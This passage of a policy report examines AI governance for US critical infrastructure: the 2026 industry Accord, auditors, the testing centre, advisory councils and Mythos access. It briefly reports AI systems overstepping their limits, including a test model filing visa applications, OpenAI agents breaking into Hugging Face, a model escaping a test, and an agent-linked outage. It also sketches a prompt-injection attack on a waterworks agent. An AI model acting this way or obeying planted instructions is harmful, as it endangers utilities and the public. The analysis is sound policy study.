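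If a model escaped from a test and entered a power company's network, the first layer should detect it, and the others should find out why the controls failed. But all four layers report within the AI developer. The power company has no role in them, although it would need to know about the intrusion before anyone else outside the developer.

The Accord initially set no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The promise about directors is weaker, since each company only "will aim" to hold a committee meeting by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

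Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The reported terms also don't require a company to publish the results. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and learn nothing for a year. By contrast, American law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and financial auditors have their own regulator. An AI auditor who works only for the company and reports only to its directors can still find serious faults, but the public would have to trust the directors to act on them.

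The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. If the companies publish good audits, lawmakers will have a tested model to copy, and if they don't, the failure will be an argument for legislation. Without publication, though, outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies did good audits.

### The task force and the science council

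The administration set up the Super Intelligence Force to put the Accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are also officials. It is a government task force, not an advisory board. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, so its 120-day term ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline.

Some of the task force's work could hold companies accountable for their conduct. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force also told companies that it would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". This warning is stronger than anything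 the Homeland Security board said to a company, but the Accord does not let the task force impose penalties. Officials would have to use existing laws, government contracts or the threat of new rules.

The task force commissioned outside advice from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and the control and accountability of AI models. At least three of the six companies in the Accord have someone on the council. Two council members, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, signed the Accord themselves, so they would be advising on whether their own promises are enough.

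By early December, the council had not published the report, and the administration had cancelled the council's first scheduled meeting in November. A careful report on three difficult subjects could easily take longer than the task force's 120 days. If the report arrives after the task force has decided what to do, the task force can use it only to justify that decision.

When the Associated Press asked about the government's AI testing centre, the White House mentioned the commission but did not respond to the specific questions, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is a small example of how an unfinished report can help officials avoid a question. The council may still produce a good report, and its advice on infrastructure will be more convincing if it talks to the people who run grids and waterworks.

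### The case for letting industry lead

One argument for industry leadership is speed. EU lawmakers needed almost six years to get from ethics guidelines to the first prohibitions, while the companies in the Accord agreed to have internal standards in place about four months after signing it. Industry leadership also draws on developers' knowledge and avoids detailed laws that may soon be out of date.

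In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can work but that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge themselves. He expects that, if left alone, the companies would measure whether AI can develop itself, how much it can help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and how well people can control it. Civil society groups would add harms such as leaks of personal data and risks to children.

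He proposes a self-regulatory organisation with the six companies as core members and a second category of members that would include users of advanced AI in finance and health care, government laboratories and public-interest groups. These members would advise on standards. If the organisation rejected their advice, they could say so publicly or take the matter to an overseer chosen by the task force.

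For example, hospitals might ask developers to warn them two weeks before replacing a model. If the six companies refused, the hospitals could publish their request and ask the overseer to intervene. Members of the Homeland Security board had no such procedure.

The proposal still leaves the decisions with the developers. It also names only finance and health care among the industries that use AI, so a power or water company would have to argue for a place. An association of water utilities could do that on behalf of many small departments.

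Nguyen takes as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. It has thousands of members, and its board includes directors who represent the public interest. The law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong. The Authority can fine or expel them, and a federal regulator supervises it. An AI organisation based on the Accord would have six core members, any of which could leave. Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether the government needs new legal powers over the organisation. Without them, the organisation would be more like an industry association than like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

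### Concern about the federal testing centre

Someone outside the companies has to check their claims, whoever leads. The natural candidate in the United States is the Commerce Department unit now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which tests advanced models for safety and capabilities.

The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April 2026, its new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. It has had only an acting head since then and no longer publishes reports on how safely models perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

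In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials, so outsiders can't easily check the details.

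Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, because a better-funded centre could test more models while publishing nothing. That would help officials but leave everyone else dependent on what officials chose to reveal.

Publication would be the simplest safeguard. If the centre released its methods and most of its results, withholding only details that would help an attacker, outsiders could notice when its conclusions didn't match its tests. Operators could also use the results to decide whether to buy a model, without waiting for the government to act.

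### Applying the accountability checklist

The review board comes closest to a full accountability relationship, even though it had no legal power over companies:

| Part | Homeland Security AI board | Cyber Safety Review Board | National AI Advisory Committee | 2026 arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does it examine? | Nobody's; it wrote guidance | Companies and agencies involved in a breach | Nobody's directly; it advised on federal policy | The six companies', mainly through their own auditors |
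| Must anyone give it information? | No | No, but Microsoft cooperated | No | Companies promised to inform their auditors and directors; an incident-reporting system is planned |
| Can it press for more? | Members could ask, but meetings were private | Yes, and it did so repeatedly | Members could question speakers in public | Auditors and officials can ask, but the Accord has no legal force |
| Does it pass judgement? | Not on any company | Yes, in public | On policies, not companies | Auditors judge controls, with no reported duty to publish |
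| What can follow? | Companies could adopt the guidelines or ignore them | Public criticism, questions from Congress, pressure from customers | Officials could adopt the advice or ignore it | Directors should fix problems; no new legal penalties |

The science council is hard to classify in the last column. It has no duty to investigate the six companies, but it could report on whether their controls are adequate. If FACA applies, the president would have to respond to a public report.

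The checklist also covers who examines each body. The secretary could dismiss members of both Homeland Security boards, but outsiders could at least read the review board's reports and decide whether it had been fair to Microsoft. They could also read and judge the National AI Advisory Committee's recommendations. In the 2026 arrangement, the auditors answer to companies and the task force answers to the president. Congress could question either, but it would first need to see the audits. It has had trouble finding out why the testing centre stopped publishing its reports.

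## Risk assessments and incidents: how AI threatens infrastructure and what operators know

Government risk assessments, technical guidance and recent incidents suggest that operators know things about AI risk that developers and officials don't, although the public record is limited. A utility that repels an attack or recovers from a software fault seldom gains much by announcing it.

### Three ways AI can harm infrastructure

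In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published safety guidelines for operators, drawing on assessments of every infrastructure sector. The guidelines divide the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*.

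In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and had Anthropic's Claude model explore it, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in control systems, but Claude identified a server that led towards the utility's operational technology and tried to log in by guessing passwords. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems. The techniques were mostly well known, but AI saved the attacker time and supplied knowledge of industrial equipment that the attacker seemed to lack. Dragos has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security for such equipment, though it also warns against hype about AI.

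CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that by November the agency had responded to numerous incidents, some at infrastructure organisations, in which intruders used AI agents to automate parts of an attack. The agents exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and at more organisations. Physical damage seems to have been limited so far. In August, Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reported that hackers had affected the water pressure in some towns, where officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed.

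No well-documented attack on an operator's own AI in a control room appears to be public. Still, CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, took the danger seriously enough to cover it in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which they published with seven other agencies in December 2025. One method they list is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model will read. For example, an attacker could use a false maintenance report to instruct a waterworks' AI agent to treat every low-pressure reading as a sign of a broken sensor. Such attacks may be rare because operators mostly use language models in their offices, not in control rooms. Victims may also have failed to notice attacks or chosen not to disclose them.

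AI systems can fail because of flaws in their design or use, without any attack. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). The outage knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked the streets. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) pointed to the danger of the cars losing contact with the people who assist them remotely. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions (Friedman, 2025, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*). Testing the cars at a single dead light would not have shown how they behave when a whole district loses its traffic signals and mobile networks.

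Some incidents don't fit neatly into one of the three categories. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, although no outside attacker had ordered it. For OpenAI, this was a failure of the AI system's design or use, but for Hugging Face it was an attack.

### What each side knows about an AI agent in a control room

Suppose a water utility adds an AI agent to its control room. The agent reads tank levels, weather forecasts and electricity prices, and proposes a pumping schedule. Once the staff approve the schedule, the agent runs the pumps.

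The developer knows how the model behaved in thousands of simulated days, which inputs tend to confuse it, and what changed in the latest version. The utility knows that its main tank must stay at least 40% full, because below that level the hospital on the hill loses pressure, and then the fire hydrants do. It also knows that if the agent fails, a technician has to drive to the pumping station and start the pumps by hand, which takes two hours.

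The tank holds 4 million litres, and the town uses 400,000 litres an hour. The developer then releases an update that saves money by letting the tank run lower before cheap overnight electricity starts.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tank level in normal operation | 70% | 50% |
| Water above the safe minimum | 1.2 million litres | 0.4 million litres |
| Time before the hospital loses pressure if the pumps stop | 3 hours | 1 hour |
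| Time needed to start the pumps by hand | 2 hours | 2 hours |

The developer's tests all pass because the agent never lets the tank fall below the 40% limit. The utility's staff see a tank above the limit and a smaller electricity bill. But if the agent fails at the wrong moment, the hospital now loses pressure an hour before the technician can restart the pumps. Nobody will notice this risk until someone compares the developer's new tank levels with the technician's travel time.

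A failure in another sector could make things worse. A power cut might stop the pumps, break the agent's internet connection and put out the traffic lights on the technician's route, all at once. The hospital would then be relying on its generators, and some of its equipment may need water for cooling.

One phone call could prevent this accident, but a board could do more by recommending a rule that leads to the call every time. For example, the rule could require developers to tell operators how each update uses up safety margins, and require operators to measure every year how long a manual takeover takes. Neither group would be likely to propose both requirements. The developer would rather not delay its updates, and the utility may not want to reveal that its night crew hasn't started the pumps by hand since it bought the agent.

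### What the December 2025 guidance asks of operators

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to plan for several of the faults in this example. An AI model can become less accurate as conditions drift from its training data, and staff who depend on it can lose the skills they need when it fails. The agencies therefore advise operators to keep a way to return to manual control or ordinary automation, decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch back, and add AI failures to their emergency plans. They also recommend testing a system away from live equipment first, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

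Operators should also ask whether they need AI. In the agencies' invented example, a company considering AI to predict generator failures sets targets before it buys, including a 25% cut in downtime. These targets give it a firmer basis for its decision than the supplier's sales presentation.

Much of the advice concerns what operators should require from suppliers. They should demand to know where a product contains AI, keep the power to turn AI features off, and get a warning if the supplier finds that its AI can give improper advice. A large electricity company can probably put these terms in a contract, but a town water department with four employees will mostly have to accept what its supplier offers. The guidance is voluntary for both. Operators on a board could be especially useful here, because they could press developers to accept standard terms that a small buyer could not negotiate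 alone.

### What auditors found in the sector risk assessments

The US government had already tried to collect operators' knowledge of AI risk. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the sector risk management agencies to assess AI risks in their sectors within 90 days and every year after. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined whether the first 17 assessments, which covered the 16 sectors and election systems, included six basic steps.

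| Step | Assessments that completed it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 of 17 | Two were incomplete |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | Nothing |
| Identify risks | 0 of 17 | Only one covered likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | One identified none |
| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 of 17 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

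Likelihood can change which problem deserves attention first. Suppose one AI fault would cost a utility $10 million but has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, while another would cost $200,000 and has a 60% chance. The expected yearly costs are $100,000 and $120,000, so the smaller fault is slightly more expensive on average. An assessment that lists only the possible damage would rank the $10 million fault first.

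Seventeen of 18 operator councils told GAO that their agency had asked for their views on AI risks, so a lack of contact with operators does not explain the gaps in the assessments. The government's template for the assessments did not cover likelihood, and the agencies also blamed the short deadline and a shortage of data. Operators may not know how often a new model will make a serious mistake, but they know how often a sensor sticks or a night shift is short of staff. Estimating likelihood depends partly on those rates, so someone has to ask operators for them.

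The Department of Homeland Security fixed some of the gaps with a new template in August 2024. CISA officials told the auditors that the department's November 2024 framework addressed the level of harm but not its likelihood. The department agreed to correct its guidance but had not done so by February 2026. By then, President Trump had revoked the order that required the assessments, and the department had paused related work during a wider review of infrastructure policy. According to GAO, the department expected to finish by 31 March 2027, more than three years after the agencies submitted the assessments.

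The auditors did not name the sectors behind their findings because the information might be sensitive. Withholding the names protects weak sectors from attackers, but it also prevents hospital patients or bank customers from finding out whether the sector they rely on is weak.

### Why operators can't simply patch or switch off their equipment

An office worker can usually install a software patch overnight. *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) explains that operational technology is harder to patch because operators can't easily take it offline and often depend on the manufacturer of ageing equipment to supply the fix. A patch that slows a controller's response by even a fraction of a second may be unacceptable, so a careful operator tests it before installing it. If a plant can install patches only during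 a yearly maintenance shutdown, a flaw discovered at a random time will remain unpatched for six months on average.

In April 2026, WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) warned water utilities that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack was shrinking from weeks to days or hours.

Switching the equipment off isn't a safe alternative. A waterworks that stops its pumps to keep an attacker out also stops supplying water, and restarting can take time and damage old machinery.

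Operators can more easily control whether outsiders can reach the equipment. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by a consultant to the industry, recommends putting control systems behind a single guarded entrance instead of trying to patch them as fast as attackers move. It cites a count of 134,000 industrial control systems that anyone on the internet can reach. Restricting access has a drawback too, because the connection an attacker could use may also let the only qualified engineer fix a pump from 50 miles away. An AI developer that wants to publish its model's discoveries needs to hear about these limits, because a deadline that suits a software company could leave a power plant exposed for months.

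### Who got access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

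None of the launch partners was a power company, a water utility or a hospital. Five of them, along with Anthropic, had been represented on the Homeland Security board. Four anonymous people told Nextgov/FCW that companies that make operational technology had complained to officials that Anthropic had left them out. One of the four said that the people choosing the first participants "weren't thinking in those terms". American Water, one of the country's largest water companies, was among the organisations that met White House cyber officials to discuss the model.

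Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications "weren't well represented" in the first group. The company estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a typical town water department would never affect that many, but an attack on the makers of its equipment might, and many of the new partners were suppliers of widely used software. Anthropic did not name the new partners, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted, so outsiders can't tell how many operators or equipment makers were included.

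The delay probably hurt utilities more by keeping the model from manufacturers than by keeping it from the utilities themselves, because a water company can't rewrite the software in a controller it bought. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. Operators with a yearly maintenance shutdown had faced that bottleneck long before Mythos.

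Access was also unreliable. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with much of the same ability but stronger safeguards, along with the restricted Mythos 5. Three days later, the White House barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). By November, Anthropic was offering newer versions of both. The shutdown had nothing to do with water, but a utility that had built its security around either model would have lost it without warning.

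### How much difference did the model make?

Some of the 10,000 flaws Anthropic reported might have been found with older tools and the same effort, so the figure doesn't show how much the model added. WaterISAC quoted Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as saying that AI had already been finding software flaws for over a year. WaterISAC itself described Mythos as speeding up known threats, not as creating a new kind of attack.

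For infrastructure, AI that helps attackers exploit flaws is probably more worrying than AI that helps them find flaws. Many operators know about weaknesses they haven't been able to repair, and an attacker who can turn a known flaw into a working attack doesn't need to discover a new one.

Some experts thought operators were paying too much attention to Mythos. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) summed up their advice to people who run operational technology as "You don't need Mythos". The Monterrey case supports their view, since the attacker relied on familiar techniques and ordinary commercial models. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that companies that get access to Mythos still have to decide what to fix first.

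That decision depends on knowledge that operators have. The same flaw may exist in a controller that runs a decorative fountain and in one that doses chlorine. A model that scans the code would detect no difference between them, but an operator knows which one could poison people and whether a mechanical valve would limit the dose if the controller failed.

Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed CISA and other officials before the launch (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). But the administration had cut CISA's funding and staff, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), and a year earlier the Department of Homeland Security had abolished both its AI board and its main council for infrastructure operators. An advisory board could not have ordered Anthropic to include anyone, but a member from a water company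 could quickly have named the manufacturers whose controllers run most American waterworks. The old AI board might not have been able to do so, since its only two members who were operators in the narrow sense ran an airline and an oil company.

### Small utilities and hospitals

Large operators have security teams that can use a new model or write to an agency, but small operators may have no security staff. In August 2026, the volunteer project DEF CON Franklin was seeking charitable grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). The project's founder said that the federal government ultimately needed to step in. An instruction to "patch promptly" won't achieve much in a town whose water security depends on charitable grants.

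State governments can't easily fill the gap. Jones (2026), in *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat to critical sectors*, covers a report that found state technology and security chiefs need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and healthcare. These officials have an interest in reporting a shortage because they are asking for larger budgets, but the charity's work suggests that the shortage is real. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky call for stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones.

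There is less public evidence about AI attacks on hospitals, and healthcare also had little representation in the first round of Project Glasswing. Hospitals share some of the difficulties of a waterworks. They can't switch off a ventilator to install a patch, and they depend on manufacturers to fix their own devices. Hospitals must also protect patients' records, so giving an AI model the data it needs for testing creates a privacy problem that doesn't arise with a pump controller.

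Sector organisations can partly make up for small operators' lack of staff. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities, told its members in *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the new model was not an emergency in itself but left them less time to act. That advice is sensible and usable, but WaterISAC's assessment of Mythos in April had relied on other people's reports about a model that few water utilities could test. A board that included such an organisation would hear about small utilities' problems, but the organisation could say little about the models without information from developers.

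### What operators may hide or resist

Operators have a good reason for secrecy, which they can also use as an excuse. A published list of unpatched controllers would help attackers, but a utility could use the same argument to hide that it never changed a default password. The public learned about the Monterrey attack because outside researchers recovered the attacker's files. A board that relied only on what operators volunteered might never have heard of it.

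A board can ask for facts that are useful to policymakers but not to attackers. Suppose 40 utilities privately report how long a manual takeover would take, and a government agency publishes only that 25 of them need more than two hours. Developers and officials would learn that an AI agent must leave a larger margin for manual takeover, without attackers learning which towns to target. The agency would need to check some of the answers, because a utility may report the time given in its emergency plan instead of the time its last drill took.

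Companies that both develop AI and run infrastructure have a further reason to shape accounts of incidents. In December 2025, a 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services affected a tool that customers use to manage their costs. Amazon's engineers had reportedly let its AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system, according to Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026). OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) records that Amazon blamed user error. The engineers may well have given the agent too much freedom, but a company that sells AI agents also has an interest in blaming the user. An operator that didn't sell AI would have had the opposite incentive, to blame the agent. Because these incentives can affect how operators explain an outage, an advisory board trying to establish the cause should ask for the logs.

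Operators may also oppose rules that their customers would welcome. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them, arguing that the agency had not followed the legal steps for making a rule. An appeals court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October. The opponents may have been right, and small utilities had reason to worry about the cost, but the withdrawal removed a check that might have caught the weak passwords and exposed equipment that AI agents now look for.

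Water companies on an AI board might therefore support mandatory testing for developers but object to mandatory security standards for themselves. Both positions could be correct, and the companies' engineers would have valuable evidence on each. But when the board considers security standards for water companies, it would also need a member of the public who uses the water and has no stake in the utility's budget.

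## The record of government councils with infrastructure operators

From 2006 to 2025, the US government consulted infrastructure operators through private councils, each covering one sector. The councils' record is only indirect evidence about AI, but it shows what happens when operators hold most of the seats, which they have never done on an AI board.

### How the partnership worked

Each of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors had two councils, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Operators and trade associations ran the sector coordinating council and chose its members. Federal, state and local agencies sat on a matching government council, which the sector risk management agency led. The chairs of the sector coordinating councils also met with each other, so a hospital association could ask the water utilities how long they expected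 an outage to last.

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave these groups a legal way to meet. A single power company could always phone an official, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) would normally have required a chartered committee and open meetings if twenty companies wanted to agree on a recommendation with officials present. Successive Homeland Security secretaries exempted CIPAC from the act, according to a 2024 notice on the government's eRulemaking Program. The council's charter (CISA, 2023) still required groups that produced joint advice to follow a designated federal officer's procedures.

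CIPAC's exemption let companies speak frankly, but it reduced public scrutiny. For example, a power company might find that one stolen password would let an intruder reach forty substations through a supplier's remote-access tool. In a private meeting, it could warn other companies that use the tool, and officials could press the supplier for a fix. But companies could use the same meeting to advise the government not to make substation security mandatory. The exemption covered both discussions, even though there is no security reason to hide that advice from the public.

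The government published a list of CIPAC's members, and journalists could still request records under the Freedom of Information Act despite the exemption. Companies could block such requests by submitting their information under a 2002 law that protects details of infrastructure weaknesses. That law remained in force after CIPAC closed, so companies still had some protection.

### What stopped when the government closed CIPAC

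The Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC and the AI Safety and Security Board in the same notice in March 2025. CyberScoop's *Trade groups worry information sharing will worsen without critical infrastructure panel* reported that Secretary Kristi Noem called the abolished committees "unnecessary", while industry witnesses told a House subcommittee that CIPAC was vital. A month later, Noem said she would bring CIPAC back with more participants.

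The closure was a kind of natural experiment because it removed a legal protection while the operators and their equipment stayed the same. In June 2025, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive interviewed 14 representatives of the healthcare, water, energy and telecommunications sectors, along with former officials and other experts. Most spoke anonymously. The table shows how far the closure can explain the changes they described.

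| Change by June 2025 | Was the closure the cause? |
|---|---|
| The oil and gas industry withheld its cyber working groups' findings from the government | Very probably; the industry was waiting for CIPAC's protections to return |
| The same industry cancelled its spring meeting with the government | Very probably; companies didn't know what they could safely share |
| Telecommunications companies paused research on AI-powered threat intelligence | Probably; a sector representative blamed the closure |
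| Hospitals' regular security meetings with the health department ended | Unclear; the department was restructuring the office responsible |
| Security alerts to hospitals slowed slightly | Unclear; CISA had lost staff and leaders |
| Some water utilities no longer had a local CISA adviser to call | No; the advisers had left the agency |

CISA lost about a third of its 3,300 staff around the same time, and new travel limits kept other officials away from industry events. A cancelled meeting could mean that companies were afraid to talk or that no official was available to attend. The oil and gas halt is the best evidence that the exemption mattered, because the companies themselves held back. An energy representative also praised the Energy Department staff's effort, so a shortage of willing officials is unlikely to fully explain the halt. However, the industry wanted its protections restored,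 and withholding the findings pressured the government to restore them.

Operators still received much of the information that the government had shared with them before the closure. The American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser said the FBI was still sharing a lot, and industry officials with security clearances still received a classified briefing every month. One water representative thought these briefings were better than the older ones, which were for small groups of leaders. The closure did more damage to what the government heard from operators, who became less willing to tell officials about their own weaknesses and could no longer easily give advice as a group.

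Later evidence is harder to interpret because a 2015 law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed from the end of September 2025 until Congress revived it in November. Some companies said they would keep sharing during the lapse, while others would not say, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank (FDD, 2026). The lapse can't explain what operators said in June, but it could explain any drop in sharing that autumn.

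None of this shows whether the closure made infrastructure less secure. Answering that would require a count of successful attacks or unrepaired flaws before and after the closure, which nobody appears to have published. Private councils did not guarantee security, since the Salt Typhoon hackers broke into telecommunications companies while CIPAC was running.

### The replacement

After more than fifteen months without a framework, the department published a notice on 1 July 2026 establishing the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). The councils advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). The table lists the four kinds of council, as Smart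 Cities Dive describes them, with an invented example of an AI question each could take up.

| Council | What it covers | An AI question it could take up |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | One sector, with separate councils for operators and government agencies | How should a waterworks test an AI agent before letting it run pumps? |
| Cross-sector | Threats and dependencies that affect several sectors | What if one model fails in banks and hospitals on the same day? |
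| Industry | An industry that serves several sectors | What should makers of control equipment tell buyers about the AI inside? |
| Regional | One part of the country | Could local utilities all switch to manual control during a long outage? |

The two new kinds of council that cross sector boundaries would suit AI well, because many sectors can use the same model. A former CISA official who worked with the old councils for over a decade argues in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that the cross-sector councils matter most, and suggests AI threats as a possible subject for one. But Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that CISA was still setting up the new structure in September. A month later, the agency's strategic plan mentioned AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA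 promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*.

Accounts of ANCHOR-CI's legal protections seem to conflict, probably because they describe different protections. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) says that ANCHOR-CI preserves them, while WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) says that a crucial one is missing. The notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, exempts ANCHOR-CI from FACA, so meetings can still be private. WaterISAC's complaint concerns liability. A water company may be willing to describe a weakness in a private meeting but fear that a regulator or court will later use its words against it.

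The framework also lasts only two years, until mid-2028, although the department can renew it as often as it likes. Even renewal would give operators little security, since the department abolished CIPAC six months after the last of several renewals of its charter.

AI developers might be able to join. Members can include "entities in emerging industries", according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology professionals, and CISA can appoint others as it sees fit. The reported membership categories don't include consumer groups, unions or civil rights organisations, so a cross-sector council on AI could bring developers and operators together in private without anyone representing patients or households.

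### Should industry or government choose the members?

Under CIPAC, industries chose their own representatives. Under ANCHOR-CI, sector risk management agencies can recommend council members, but CISA's director makes the final decision and can remove anyone on a council. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, still describes the sector councils as self-organised and self-governed. Operators may well continue to run their own meetings, but they no longer make the final decision on membership.

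The former CISA official recalls that when industry chose council members, membership could be stagnant and each sector's own rules could keep newcomers out. If large water companies dominate their council, they have little reason to recruit a small utility that wants different rules. Operators will also tend to choose spokespeople who oppose costly mandates, which raises the risk of capture, especially because the public cannot watch the discussion.

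Government selection could correct some of this. The notice requires councils to reflect the different sizes and locations of their sector's organisations, and regional councils must give rural operators access. But the effect of this requirement depends on the director who applies it. Suppose the water council objects to cuts in CISA's free security scans. A director who supports the cuts could replace the most vocal members with friendlier ones, also from utilities of various sizes, and the council would look as representative as before. The dismissals of January 2025 and Feinstein and Hemel's findings on political appointments make this a realistic worry.

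Less independent members might also bring officials less information. Kelly Rae Murray, another former CISA official, warns in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that more federal control could affect the independence that made the councils useful for candid discussion. Murray now runs an organisation that coordinates operators across sectors, which might gain from a larger role for such groups. But another of Murray's points is easy to check. The notice leaves out many of the rules on ethics, membership lists and records that CIPAC's charter contained, though later bylaws may supply them.

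The two methods can be combined. FDD recommends that CISA publish its eligibility requirements, explain its decisions and let sectors nominate representatives. It would also help to limit the grounds on which the director can remove a member, as EU rules do for the Commission and its Scientific Panel. Together, these rules would prevent industry from keeping out every small utility and the director from quietly removing a critic.

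### The large companies' own alliance

Some large operators organized without waiting for the government. Geller (2026) reported in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that several of them, including AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard, founded the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. According to CyberMaterial, it grew out of a working group of executives that had advised the Biden and first Trump administrations. By September it had nearly fifty member companies in six sectors: communications, energy, finance, information technology, transport and water.

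In its announcement, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) lists the cyber risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first among its priorities. It also wants to make widely shared open-source software safer and to influence public policy. Its members include AI suppliers such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, as well as banks and power companies that buy AI. Five of the chief executives it lists, including those of Delta, Microsoft and Nvidia, were also on the Homeland Security AI board. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the seven information technology companies it lists.

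The alliance could do a lot of good by spreading safeguards quickly. For example, a bank that has learned to limit what an AI agent may change on its network could teach a power company to do the same within weeks, without waiting for a government council. But the alliance is private and can meet in secret and still lobby, and its members decide what the public hears.

It also can't represent small utilities, even though it promises to share best practices with operators "of all sizes". Sixteen of its members are financial companies, and members join at the chief executive level. Large companies have staff on call, so they might, for example, support a rule that gives operators ten days to install an urgent patch. A town water department whose contractor visits once a month could not comply. The town would welcome advice on patching, but it would also need a say in the deadline.

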